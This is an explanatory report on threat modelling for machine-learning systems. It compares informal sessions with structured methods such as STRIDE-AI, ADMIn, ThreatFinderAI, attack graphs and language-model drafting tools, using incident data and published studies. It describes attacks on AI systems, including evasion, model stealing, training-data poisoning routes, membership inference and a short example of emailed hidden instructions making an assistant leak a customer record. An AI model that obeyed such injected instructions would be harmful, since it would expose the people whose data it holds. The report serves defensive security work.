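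The participants' jobs also affected what they considered most important. Of 18 technicians, 16 chose a digital security tool, such as a firewall or server, as their central asset. Four of the six support staff chose something less technical, such as funding, policies or relationships with other organisations. One person recommended a formal agreement with law-enforcement agencies so that sharing threat information wouldn't depend on personal contacts. Technicians alone might not have raised this.

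Microsoft's own figures, which are sometimes offered as evidence too, don't show how much threat modelling reduces vulnerabilities. According to Kumar and colleagues, the number of reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, after the company introduced its Security Development Lifecycle, but that programme includes many practices besides threat modelling.

### What real incidents suggest

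Questions about data and access would be especially valuable if most real incidents began with ordinary failures. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) built a database of 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and newly collected cases for *When Your AI Becomes a Target*. They concluded that many of the incidents resulted from failing to follow known good practice in security and privacy. They thought access control might help against direct attacks on AI, but found little research on what good practice would be for such attacks.

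The 139-person survey had similar results. Of the 15 circumventions that people described clearly enough to classify, ten appeared to be data breaches or other ordinary failures. However, the same research group ran both studies, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

Both also depend on which incidents people notice and report. A stolen database may turn up for sale, and an unexpected cloud bill may reveal that someone is using a company's computers. A backdoor can stay hidden until its owner uses it, and even then the result may look like an ordinary error. Suppose that companies suffer 100 access failures and 100 poisonings in a year. If they report 60 of the access failures but only 5 of the poisonings, a database of these reports will attribute

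60 / (60 + 5) ≈ 92%

of incidents to access failures, although both were equally common.

After almost any incident, an investigator can look back and find a recommended practice that the company didn't follow. To show that the omission caused the incident, the investigator would also need to know how often companies with the same omission had no incident.

Newer collections are much larger but don't settle the question. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reporting AI security incidents, compares nine of them as they stood in June 2025. Five of the nine appear below.

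| Collection | Entries | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's AI incidents monitor | Over 4,500 | News and research papers |
| huntr | Over 1,500 | Submissions from registered users |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,000 | News and research papers |
| Grosse and colleagues' database | 32 | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE's case studies | 31 | News and research papers |

The totals aren't comparable because the OECD's monitor includes ethical problems and the use of AI to attack others, huntr lists ordinary security flaws, and the AI Incident Database mostly covers matters other than security. Collections based on news and research papers may also favour unusual attacks, since a wrongly set permission is less interesting to write about. Their bias could therefore be the opposite of the bias in companies' own reports.

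Confidentiality also makes flaws in models harder to investigate. Anyone can inspect the code of public software, but reproducing an attack on a model may require its data or weights, which companies keep secret. *Mind the Gap* argues that AI security needs its own reporting process, overseen by an independent body.

In a newer collection of real-world AI security incidents, Adversa AI (2025) attributes 35% to simple prompts. The company sells security testing for AI, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and the figure depends on which incidents it chose to include. If the figure is even roughly right, a group that asks only who can reach the data will miss many attacks by permitted users.

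Other recent cases do support asking the plainer questions. The developer site DZone describes how an AI agent from the security company CodeWall found a flaw in an AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey. Some endpoints answered requests without a login, and the agent used details in the error messages to probe further. McKinsey closed the endpoints within 24 hours of learning about them, and said nobody outside CodeWall's exercise had gained unauthorised access to client data.

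An operator needs no knowledge of machine learning to check which addresses can be accessed without a password. The consequences of leaving one open are more specific to AI. DZone warns that when a company stores system prompts in the same database as user data, an intruder may be able to change how the AI behaves as well as read records.

The incident records give moderate support to starting with data and access. Data and access failures happen, participants can often find them, and fixing them can also obstruct attacks on the model. The records can't show that other threats are rare, so they don't justify ending the session once the access table is complete.

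### The case for informality

The most obvious advantage of an informal session is that it takes less time, mainly because the group writes less. Seven people in a 90-minute session spend 10.5 person-hours. The student teams spent 25 hours on a small diagram, but about half of that went on writing up the threats, so their search took roughly as long as the informal session. With larger diagrams, the teams' searches took about 49 hours, but a 90-minute session couldn't cover a system of that size.

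A structured method can also be quick. New York's staff learned theirs in an hour and applied it in less than an hour. A team that avoids structure only because it lacks time may be giving up the benefits unnecessarily.

Shared understanding is harder to measure, but participants report it. After Bieringer and colleagues' interviews, some people said they had become more aware of attacks on machine learning, and many asked about defences. In New York, 12 of the 25 participants said the exercise had shown them capabilities, needs or weaknesses they had never considered. They did that structured exercise individually, so this benefit does not require a group or an informal format. A group adds the chance to combine facts that different people know, as in the invented fraud-classifier session.

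The argument for holding informal discussions early is stronger. They don't need a finished design, so a team can hold them while it is still choosing its data sources and suppliers. The student teams found threats more slowly when the system was larger and more detailed, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Threats found early are also easier to act on. For example, before signing a contract with a labelling company, a team can still add a condition about deleting the data.

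### The case against it

The most serious weakness of an informal session is that it depends on who attends. In a structured session, the group can use a catalogue to find threats such as membership inference, even if nobody there has heard of them. An informal group relies on someone remembering them. If a company's only specialist in attacks on models is ill, the group may produce a convincing list of threats such as stolen passwords and leaked files without noticing that it has missed the attacks on models.

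A structured method reduces this dependence but does not remove it. The student teams all used the same catalogue, yet the number of correct threats they found ranged from 8 to 53. The New York study found that job role affected what people worked on, but it found no significant effect of role, education or experience on the accuracy of their work. A group can be right about everything it discusses and still miss an important subject.

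Coverage tends to be uneven even with a checklist. For denial of service, the students missed nearly three times as many threats as they found. For repudiation, they reported about as many wrong threats as right ones, often because the descriptions were too vague to show how an attack would work. An informal group can check its coverage by looking for assets on the diagram that have no notes beside them. Such an asset may be safe, or the group may not include anyone who understands it.

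Threat analysis in general also has no "definition-of-done", as Mbaka and Tuma (2024) note in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*. Analysts have to check the threats they have already identified, which slows them down. A team using a structured method can at least say that it has gone through every item in a catalogue, whereas an informal session usually ends because time is up or nobody has more to say.

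A team can get a rough idea of what it has missed by using a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Two groups analyse the same sketch separately. If one finds *n*₁ threats, the other finds *n*₂ and they have *m* in common, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. Suppose that the groups find 20 and 15 threats, with 10 in common. The estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the two groups have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 of an estimated 30 threats, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that the groups work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. If neither group knows about membership inference, the estimate will leave it out too, so the true number is probably higher. The method also doubles the work, so it suits an occasional check better than every session.

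### Is there a controlled comparison?

Researchers have run controlled experiments on threat modelling for ordinary software. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeats a test of two versions of the STRIDE technique. *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* reports an experiment in which people solved security tasks for an application built from many small services.

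No similar experiment appears to have compared informal discussion with a structured method on a machine-learning system. The closest is Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' 2026 study, but it compares three established methods with one another. Without such an experiment, a team can't know whether its members would have found more of the threats to their model with a catalogue than by talking for the same length of time.

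## What do the starting questions miss, and do structured methods fill the gaps?

Tracing data, access and retirement mainly reveals forgotten copies and access that someone shouldn't have. It works less well when the harm comes from access the team meant to give or from answers that people trust too much. Five extra questions cover the most common gaps.

| Threat | Why the starting questions miss it | Question to add |
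|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The attacker sends an ordinary query, which the access table allows | What input would get an attacker the answer they want? |
| Model stealing | Every query is permitted, and only the total is a problem | What could a customer build from a year of our answers? |
| Excessive permissions for an AI agent | Each permission has a good reason, and the danger comes from the combination | What is the worst thing the agent can do before a person has to approve it? |
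| Over-reliance on outputs | The data is genuine and the access is correct, but the answer is wrong | Who acts on this answer, and how would they notice a mistake? |
| Harm to people outside the organisation | People with no login and no data in the system appear in none of the tables | Who could this hurt who has never heard of it? |

In the fraud-classifier example, a criminal with stolen card numbers could buy small items at different shops and note which payments go through. The criminal needs no password and alters no data, so the source inventory and the access table would both look fine.

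Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, asked eight experts to compare features of attacks in pairs, such as the access an attack needs and the damage it does. In the resulting ranking, the most severe attacks included evasion and model stealing by attackers who can only send queries. Poisoning ranked low, which the researchers attributed to its need for write access to the training data. The ranking predates research showing how cheaply an attacker can get bad data into web-scale datasets, so poisoning's low rank applies better to privately collected data.

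Permissions that a system needs for its job can be dangerous in combination. Suppose an assistant reads incoming email, looks up customer records and sends replies. A stranger could email it hidden instructions that make it reply with a customer's record.

Over-reliance on the assistant can cause harm without an attacker. If the assistant misreads a price and an employee copies it into a contract, nobody has broken a rule about data or access. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want threat-modelling methods to show where a wrong output could go, who has to check it, and where too much trust would create a security problem. The same tracing can reveal harm to outsiders if the group follows each output beyond the company. For example, the assistant might confuse someone with a debtor of the same name, and that person may never learn that the system exists.

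### STRIDE-AI, with one asset in full

Structured methods are meant to make such questions systematic. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) applies the STRIDE checklist to the assets of a machine-learning pipeline. The analyst lists the assets, works out how each could fail, decides which of six security properties a failure would violate, and identifies the STRIDE threat type that matches each violated property.

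| Property | Meaning for a machine-learning system | Threat if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Anyone can verify that an output came from this model | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised outsiders cannot change or add to the information that the model uses or produces | Tampering |
| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Using the model reveals only its input and output | Information disclosure |
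| Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs | Elevation of privilege |

Mauri and Damiani define confidentiality more precisely for training data. Let *F* be the model trained on a data set that contains the record *e*, and let *F*′ be the model trained on the same set with *e* replaced by a random record *r*. The training set is confidential if someone observing *F* can learn no more about *e* than someone observing *F*′. A successful membership inference attack breaks this condition, because the attacker can tell from *F* that *e* was in the data.

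Their case study is a renewable energy company that uses a model to predict equipment failures. One of its assets is the stream of labelled data that trains the model, and the analysis runs as follows:

1. **Describe the asset.** Sensors at power sites send readings to data loggers, which sign them. The company adds labels on its own platform and sends the labelled readings to an outside platform for training.
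2. **List the failure modes.** Labelled data fails if someone removes enough records, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels.
3. **Choose the properties.** These failures violate authenticity and integrity.
4. **Read off the threats.** The matching threats are spoofing and tampering.
5. **Work out the conditions.** For spoofing, an attacker would have to pose as one platform when communicating with the other. For tampering, an attacker could add false readings or change the labels on real ones. The loggers' signatures rule out false readings. They don't protect the labels, because the company adds those after the loggers have signed.
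6. **Score the threats.** The analyst uses DREAD, which averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Spoofing gets (5 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 7) / 5 = 4.0 and tampering gets (7 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 5) / 5 = 4.4, both medium risks.

Step 5 is the most valuable because working through the two ways to tamper shows that the labels need their own protection, such as a second signature after labelling. In an informal session, someone might say "the readings are signed" and the group might move on without noticing this. The scores add little. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that people score the same threat differently under DREAD, so a gap of 0.4 is too small to decide which threat to fix first.

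The method also depends heavily on step 3. The full case study lists nine data assets, including the model's parameters, and assigns confidentiality to none of them, so its threats include neither information disclosure nor model theft. That may be reasonable for readings from power equipment, but an analyst who made the same choices for medical records would miss membership inference despite following every step.

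### Attack lists and diagramming tools

*ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024), short for attacks on dataset, model and input, starts from attacks instead of assets. A team using it takes a standard diagram of how developers build AI software, deletes the steps it doesn't use, adds any that are missing, and checks each step against a list of known attacks. The list includes evasion, model stealing and prompt injection, so it covers some of the gaps in the starting questions, but it has no entry for an agent's permissions or for over-reliance.

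The researchers tried ADMIn with the developers of two products. One was an app that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals from photographs. Its data and code were public, so theft didn't matter, but an attacker could poison the public photo collection that supplied its training data. The trial with the other product, which detects potholes and similar road problems, showed that developers can still dismiss a listed threat because of a weak assumption. They ruled out interception of data because they trusted their cloud provider's security, and denial of service because only known clients could use the software, although an attacker could steal a client's password.

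*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that automates part of the search for threats. Its diagram editor has 72 symbols for assets such as training data and prompts. The user names the most important asset and security goal, then draws the system. The software extracts the assets from the drawing and searches a catalogue for related threats. The user selects the relevant threats, looks up countermeasures and can estimate the cost of the remaining risks.

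To test the tool, the researchers asked seven people without cybersecurity knowledge to recreate a threat model of a healthcare platform. Four specialists had identified 44 threats to the platform. Four of the seven participants found all the relevant ones, including a pharmacist with little understanding of AI. This is encouraging, but the tool's catalogue of 96 threats included the specialists' 44, so someone who selected everything would have found them all. The paper doesn't report how many irrelevant threats the participants chose, and the study had no comparison group without the tool.

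A second trial, at a legal advice company that wanted a language model to draft objection letters, shows how filtering by goal can hide a gap. The company chose confidentiality of customer data as its main goal, so the tool displayed only four of the ten assets it had found. It considered errors in the letters less critical because an adviser would check each one by hand. Asking about over-reliance would challenge the assumption that the adviser will keep reading carefully after hundreds of good letters.

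The tool's catalogue combines several public sources, including MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange. ATLAS groups attack techniques by tactic, the attacker's aim at each stage, from scouting the target to stealing data. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) reports that ATLAS contained 14 tactics and 58 techniques in early 2025. The AI Exchange also covers countermeasures. Those suggested for the legal advice company were removing personal details from prompts and checking outputs for sensitive data.

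A facilitator can use both catalogues without special software. ATLAS helps a group follow an attack from start to finish, while the AI Exchange is more useful for choosing a defence. Both change over time, and ThreatFinderAI searches stored copies. A team should therefore check the current versions online and note the date in its threat register.

### Attack graphs

Going through assets one at a time can miss threats that arise only from interactions between them. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cites a test on power-grid equipment in which STRIDE worked well for single components but could miss such threats. Attack graphs are designed to find them.

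Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source tool for analysing ordinary networks, with rules about models and training data. Each rule gives the conditions for one step of an attack. For example, one kind of evasion is possible if the model is vulnerable to it and the attacker can query the model and knows what task it performs. Their software applies the rules to a description of the company's servers, firewalls and known weaknesses, and finds every route to the attacker's goal.

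In the researchers' demonstration, the goal is to make a model give a wrong answer, and there are two routes:

- The attacker queries the public prediction service until an evasive input works.
- The attacker breaks into the web server, uses it to reach the database of training data, exploits a flaw there and poisons the data before the next hourly retraining.

The risk of a route is its impact multiplied by the probability of success at each step that exploits a weakness. For evasion, this gives

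0.33 × 0.61 ≈ 0.20

and for poisoning,

0.66 × 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 ≈ 0.10.

Poisoning has twice the impact of evasion, but it requires three successful exploits, so the company should deal with evasion first. A review of data sources and access might have put poisoning first, because it involves two break-ins and evasion involves none.

The probabilities are standard values for low, medium and high difficulty, not measured rates of success. If the last step of the poisoning route were rated easiest instead of hardest, its probability would rise from 0.35 to 0.71 and both routes would score 0.20. The map of routes is therefore more reliable than their ranking. Someone also has to describe the whole network in a form the software can read, which is a lot of work for a system small enough to draw on a whiteboard.

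### Three methods on one company's system

In July 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested three structured methods on a small company's email-processing system, which had 10 processes and 27 data flows. The methods were ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI, and the AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) framework, which lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets. The researchers chose them from eight papers, narrowed down from 337 results in a June 2025 search.

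The researchers focused on the system's four AI-assisted processes and the data entering and leaving them. They then checked whether each method had found threats in the categories of the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications, a list that security practitioners compiled.

| OWASP category | AIaaS framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
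| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling (using outputs without checking them) | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act) | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption (requests that exhaust computing resources) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

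None of the three methods covered more than four of the nine applicable categories. All three missed excessive agency and misinformation, which resemble two of the gaps in the starting questions. A team that used one of these methods instead of the extra questions would still have those gaps.

The methods also missed the supply chain, which a source inventory covers. The company's system relies on a language model from Microsoft's Azure service, so the inventory would need a row for that model and its supplier. An analyst who replaced the starting questions with one of these methods could therefore overlook the supply chain. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) proposes a method that might do better, because the analyst lists what attackers could control in the product and in anything taken from suppliers.

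The OWASP list is also an incomplete measure. The version that Jedrzejewski and colleagues described in 2025 had separate entries for over-reliance and model theft. The version in the 2026 study has neither, so the table can't show how well the methods deal with model theft. The AIaaS framework, for example, includes model theft and evasion, but the table doesn't credit it separately for either.

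Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods on seven aspects, including how well each identified important threats and how much effort it would take. ThreatFinderAI, the only one of the three with its own software, scored highest on every aspect. All three methods got their lowest scores for threats involving people's behaviour. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team wouldn't have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. For regular use, the developers wanted templates, a short training session and a link to the system where they track their work.

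The developers rated a report about the methods without applying any of them, so their effort scores are predictions. The report also included how many OWASP categories each method had covered, which may have influenced their ratings. The researchers did the analysis themselves. They had to decide which category each threat belonged to, and they left out unclear cases. They studied only one system and did not run an informal session for comparison.

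### Threat models drafted by language models

Several research groups now use language models to draft threat models. Jedrzejewski and colleagues designed ThreMoLIA for applications that themselves contain a language model. The software finds relevant design documents, earlier threat models and attack catalogues, and adds them to the prompt. It then checks the draft and scores its quality. The researchers expected this check to be difficult because there was no agreed way to measure a threat model's quality.

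*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* reports a later test of ThreMoLIA, using the GPT-5 language model, on two deliberately insecure applications. It compares ThreMoLIA with an older Microsoft tool that generates threats from fixed rules.

| Application | Known weaknesses | ThreMoLIA | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, a cloud service | 7 | 7 | 4 |
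| VulnBank, a bank, without extra documents | 63 | 46 | 35 |
| VulnBank, with extra documents and two sets of results combined | 63 | 58 | 35 |

Microsoft's tool missed all ten weaknesses in the bank's AI customer support, while the best versions of ThreMoLIA found all ten. Giving ThreMoLIA more information didn't always help. It found 54 of the bank's weaknesses with some extra documentation and 52 with more, but combining the two sets of results gave 58.

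*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* measures only coverage, the share of known weaknesses that the drafts mention. A draft with 60 useful threats would score the same if it also contained 600 irrelevant ones. The tool's own developers ran the test, and an expert had to judge whether each threat matched a weakness. The applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk.

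Irrelevant threats matter because someone has to read them. Precision is the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall is the share of real threats that a tool finds. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024) reports that three existing approaches scored below 0.6 for precision and below 0.30 for recall in a test on banking systems. A language model with special training and prompts scored above 0.70 for both. Up to three in ten of its reported threats could still be wrong, and the model could miss up to three in ten real ones.

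*PriMod4AI* (2026) describes a tool that identifies privacy threats by combining the LINDDUN checklist with about 30 sources on attacks against models. The researchers tested it on a face-recognition login and a self-driving system. The tool reproduced between 77.5% and 85.2% of the threat categories that another language-model tool had found. The researchers had no expert list of threats to compare with, so these figures measure the similarity between two tools that could share the same mistakes.

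They also ran the tool with two language models, whose outputs agreed on 78% of threats for the face-recognition system and about 72% for the self-driving one. The paper gives kappa scores, which correct for chance agreement, of 0.75 and 0.69. These can't be right for yes-or-no judgements, because 78% agreement allows a kappa of at most about 0.58. The percentages may also be too high, because the researchers treated two threats as the same if their names shared more than a fifth of their words. By that rule, "model inversion attack" and "model extraction attack" count as one threat, although the first reconstructs training data and the second copies the model.

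Newer work addresses agents and complete attack routes. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds threats specific to agents to the STRIDE checklist, and uses several models to read a system diagram and another to combine their answers. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes agents that draw up attack trees from a team's code. The paper warns that these agents can invent threats, so the software rejects any that mention a component the system doesn't have, and an expert reviews the rest. Language models scored the results, and could share blind spots with the models that produced them.

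Language models can also make mistakes in simple classification. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested whether they could assign six mobile-network threats to the correct STRIDE types. Some answers contained invented material or labels that don't exist in STRIDE. In others, the label contradicted the model's explanation.

People may not catch these errors. In a pilot experiment with 41 participants, Mbaka and Tuma found that everyone given a language model's advice about threats accepted its first answer. The groups with this advice also reported more false threats. Most of these participants knew little about security, which may explain part of the result, but inexperienced teams are also the most likely to want such a tool.

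A study of a related task suggests using both people and language models. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), 40 people attacked a test system to find weaknesses, half of them with access to a language model. The group with the model found 104 different problems and the other group found 62. But the group without the model found 16 problems that the other group missed, and 11 of those were high-risk or critical. The highest-scoring individual also worked without the model. The study measured hands-on testing, so its numbers may not carry over to threat modelling.

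### When is more structure worth the cost?

The five extra questions take a few minutes each, so every team can afford them. A structured method costs much more, and the value depends on what a missed threat could do. Let *C* be the cost of the extra analysis, *L* the loss from a serious failure, and *p* the probability that the analysis leads the team to prevent that failure. The analysis pays for itself if

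*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the analysis takes 20 person-hours at £75 an hour, or £1,500. If a failure would cost £300,000, the analysis is worthwhile if *p* exceeds 0.5%. For an internal tool whose worst failure would cost £3,000, *p* would have to exceed 50%, which is unlikely for any method. *L* should include harm to people outside the company, even if the company would not have to pay for it.

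Nobody has measured *p* for machine-learning systems, but some conditions should raise it, and each suggests a different kind of structure:

- If nobody in the group can explain how evasion or membership inference works, the facilitator should go through ADMIn's list or the OWASP AI Exchange.
- If a mistake could injure someone or would be impossible to undo, the team should take its most important assets through STRIDE-AI.
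- If the system has too many servers and accounts for people to follow the routes by eye, an attack graph is worth the preparation.
- If an agent can act without approval, the team should list its permissions in combination, since none of the three methods in the 2026 comparison covered this.

The group can add a language model's draft to any of these methods with little effort. People should make their own list first, so that the draft doesn't limit what they think of, and then check every suggestion against the diagram.

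A team that is still unsure can try a structured method on one important asset for two hours. It should count only threats that are new to the group and serious enough to act on. If there are several, the method is worth trying on a second asset. If there are none, the team should use the remaining time to fix threats it already knows about, and try the method again when the system changes.
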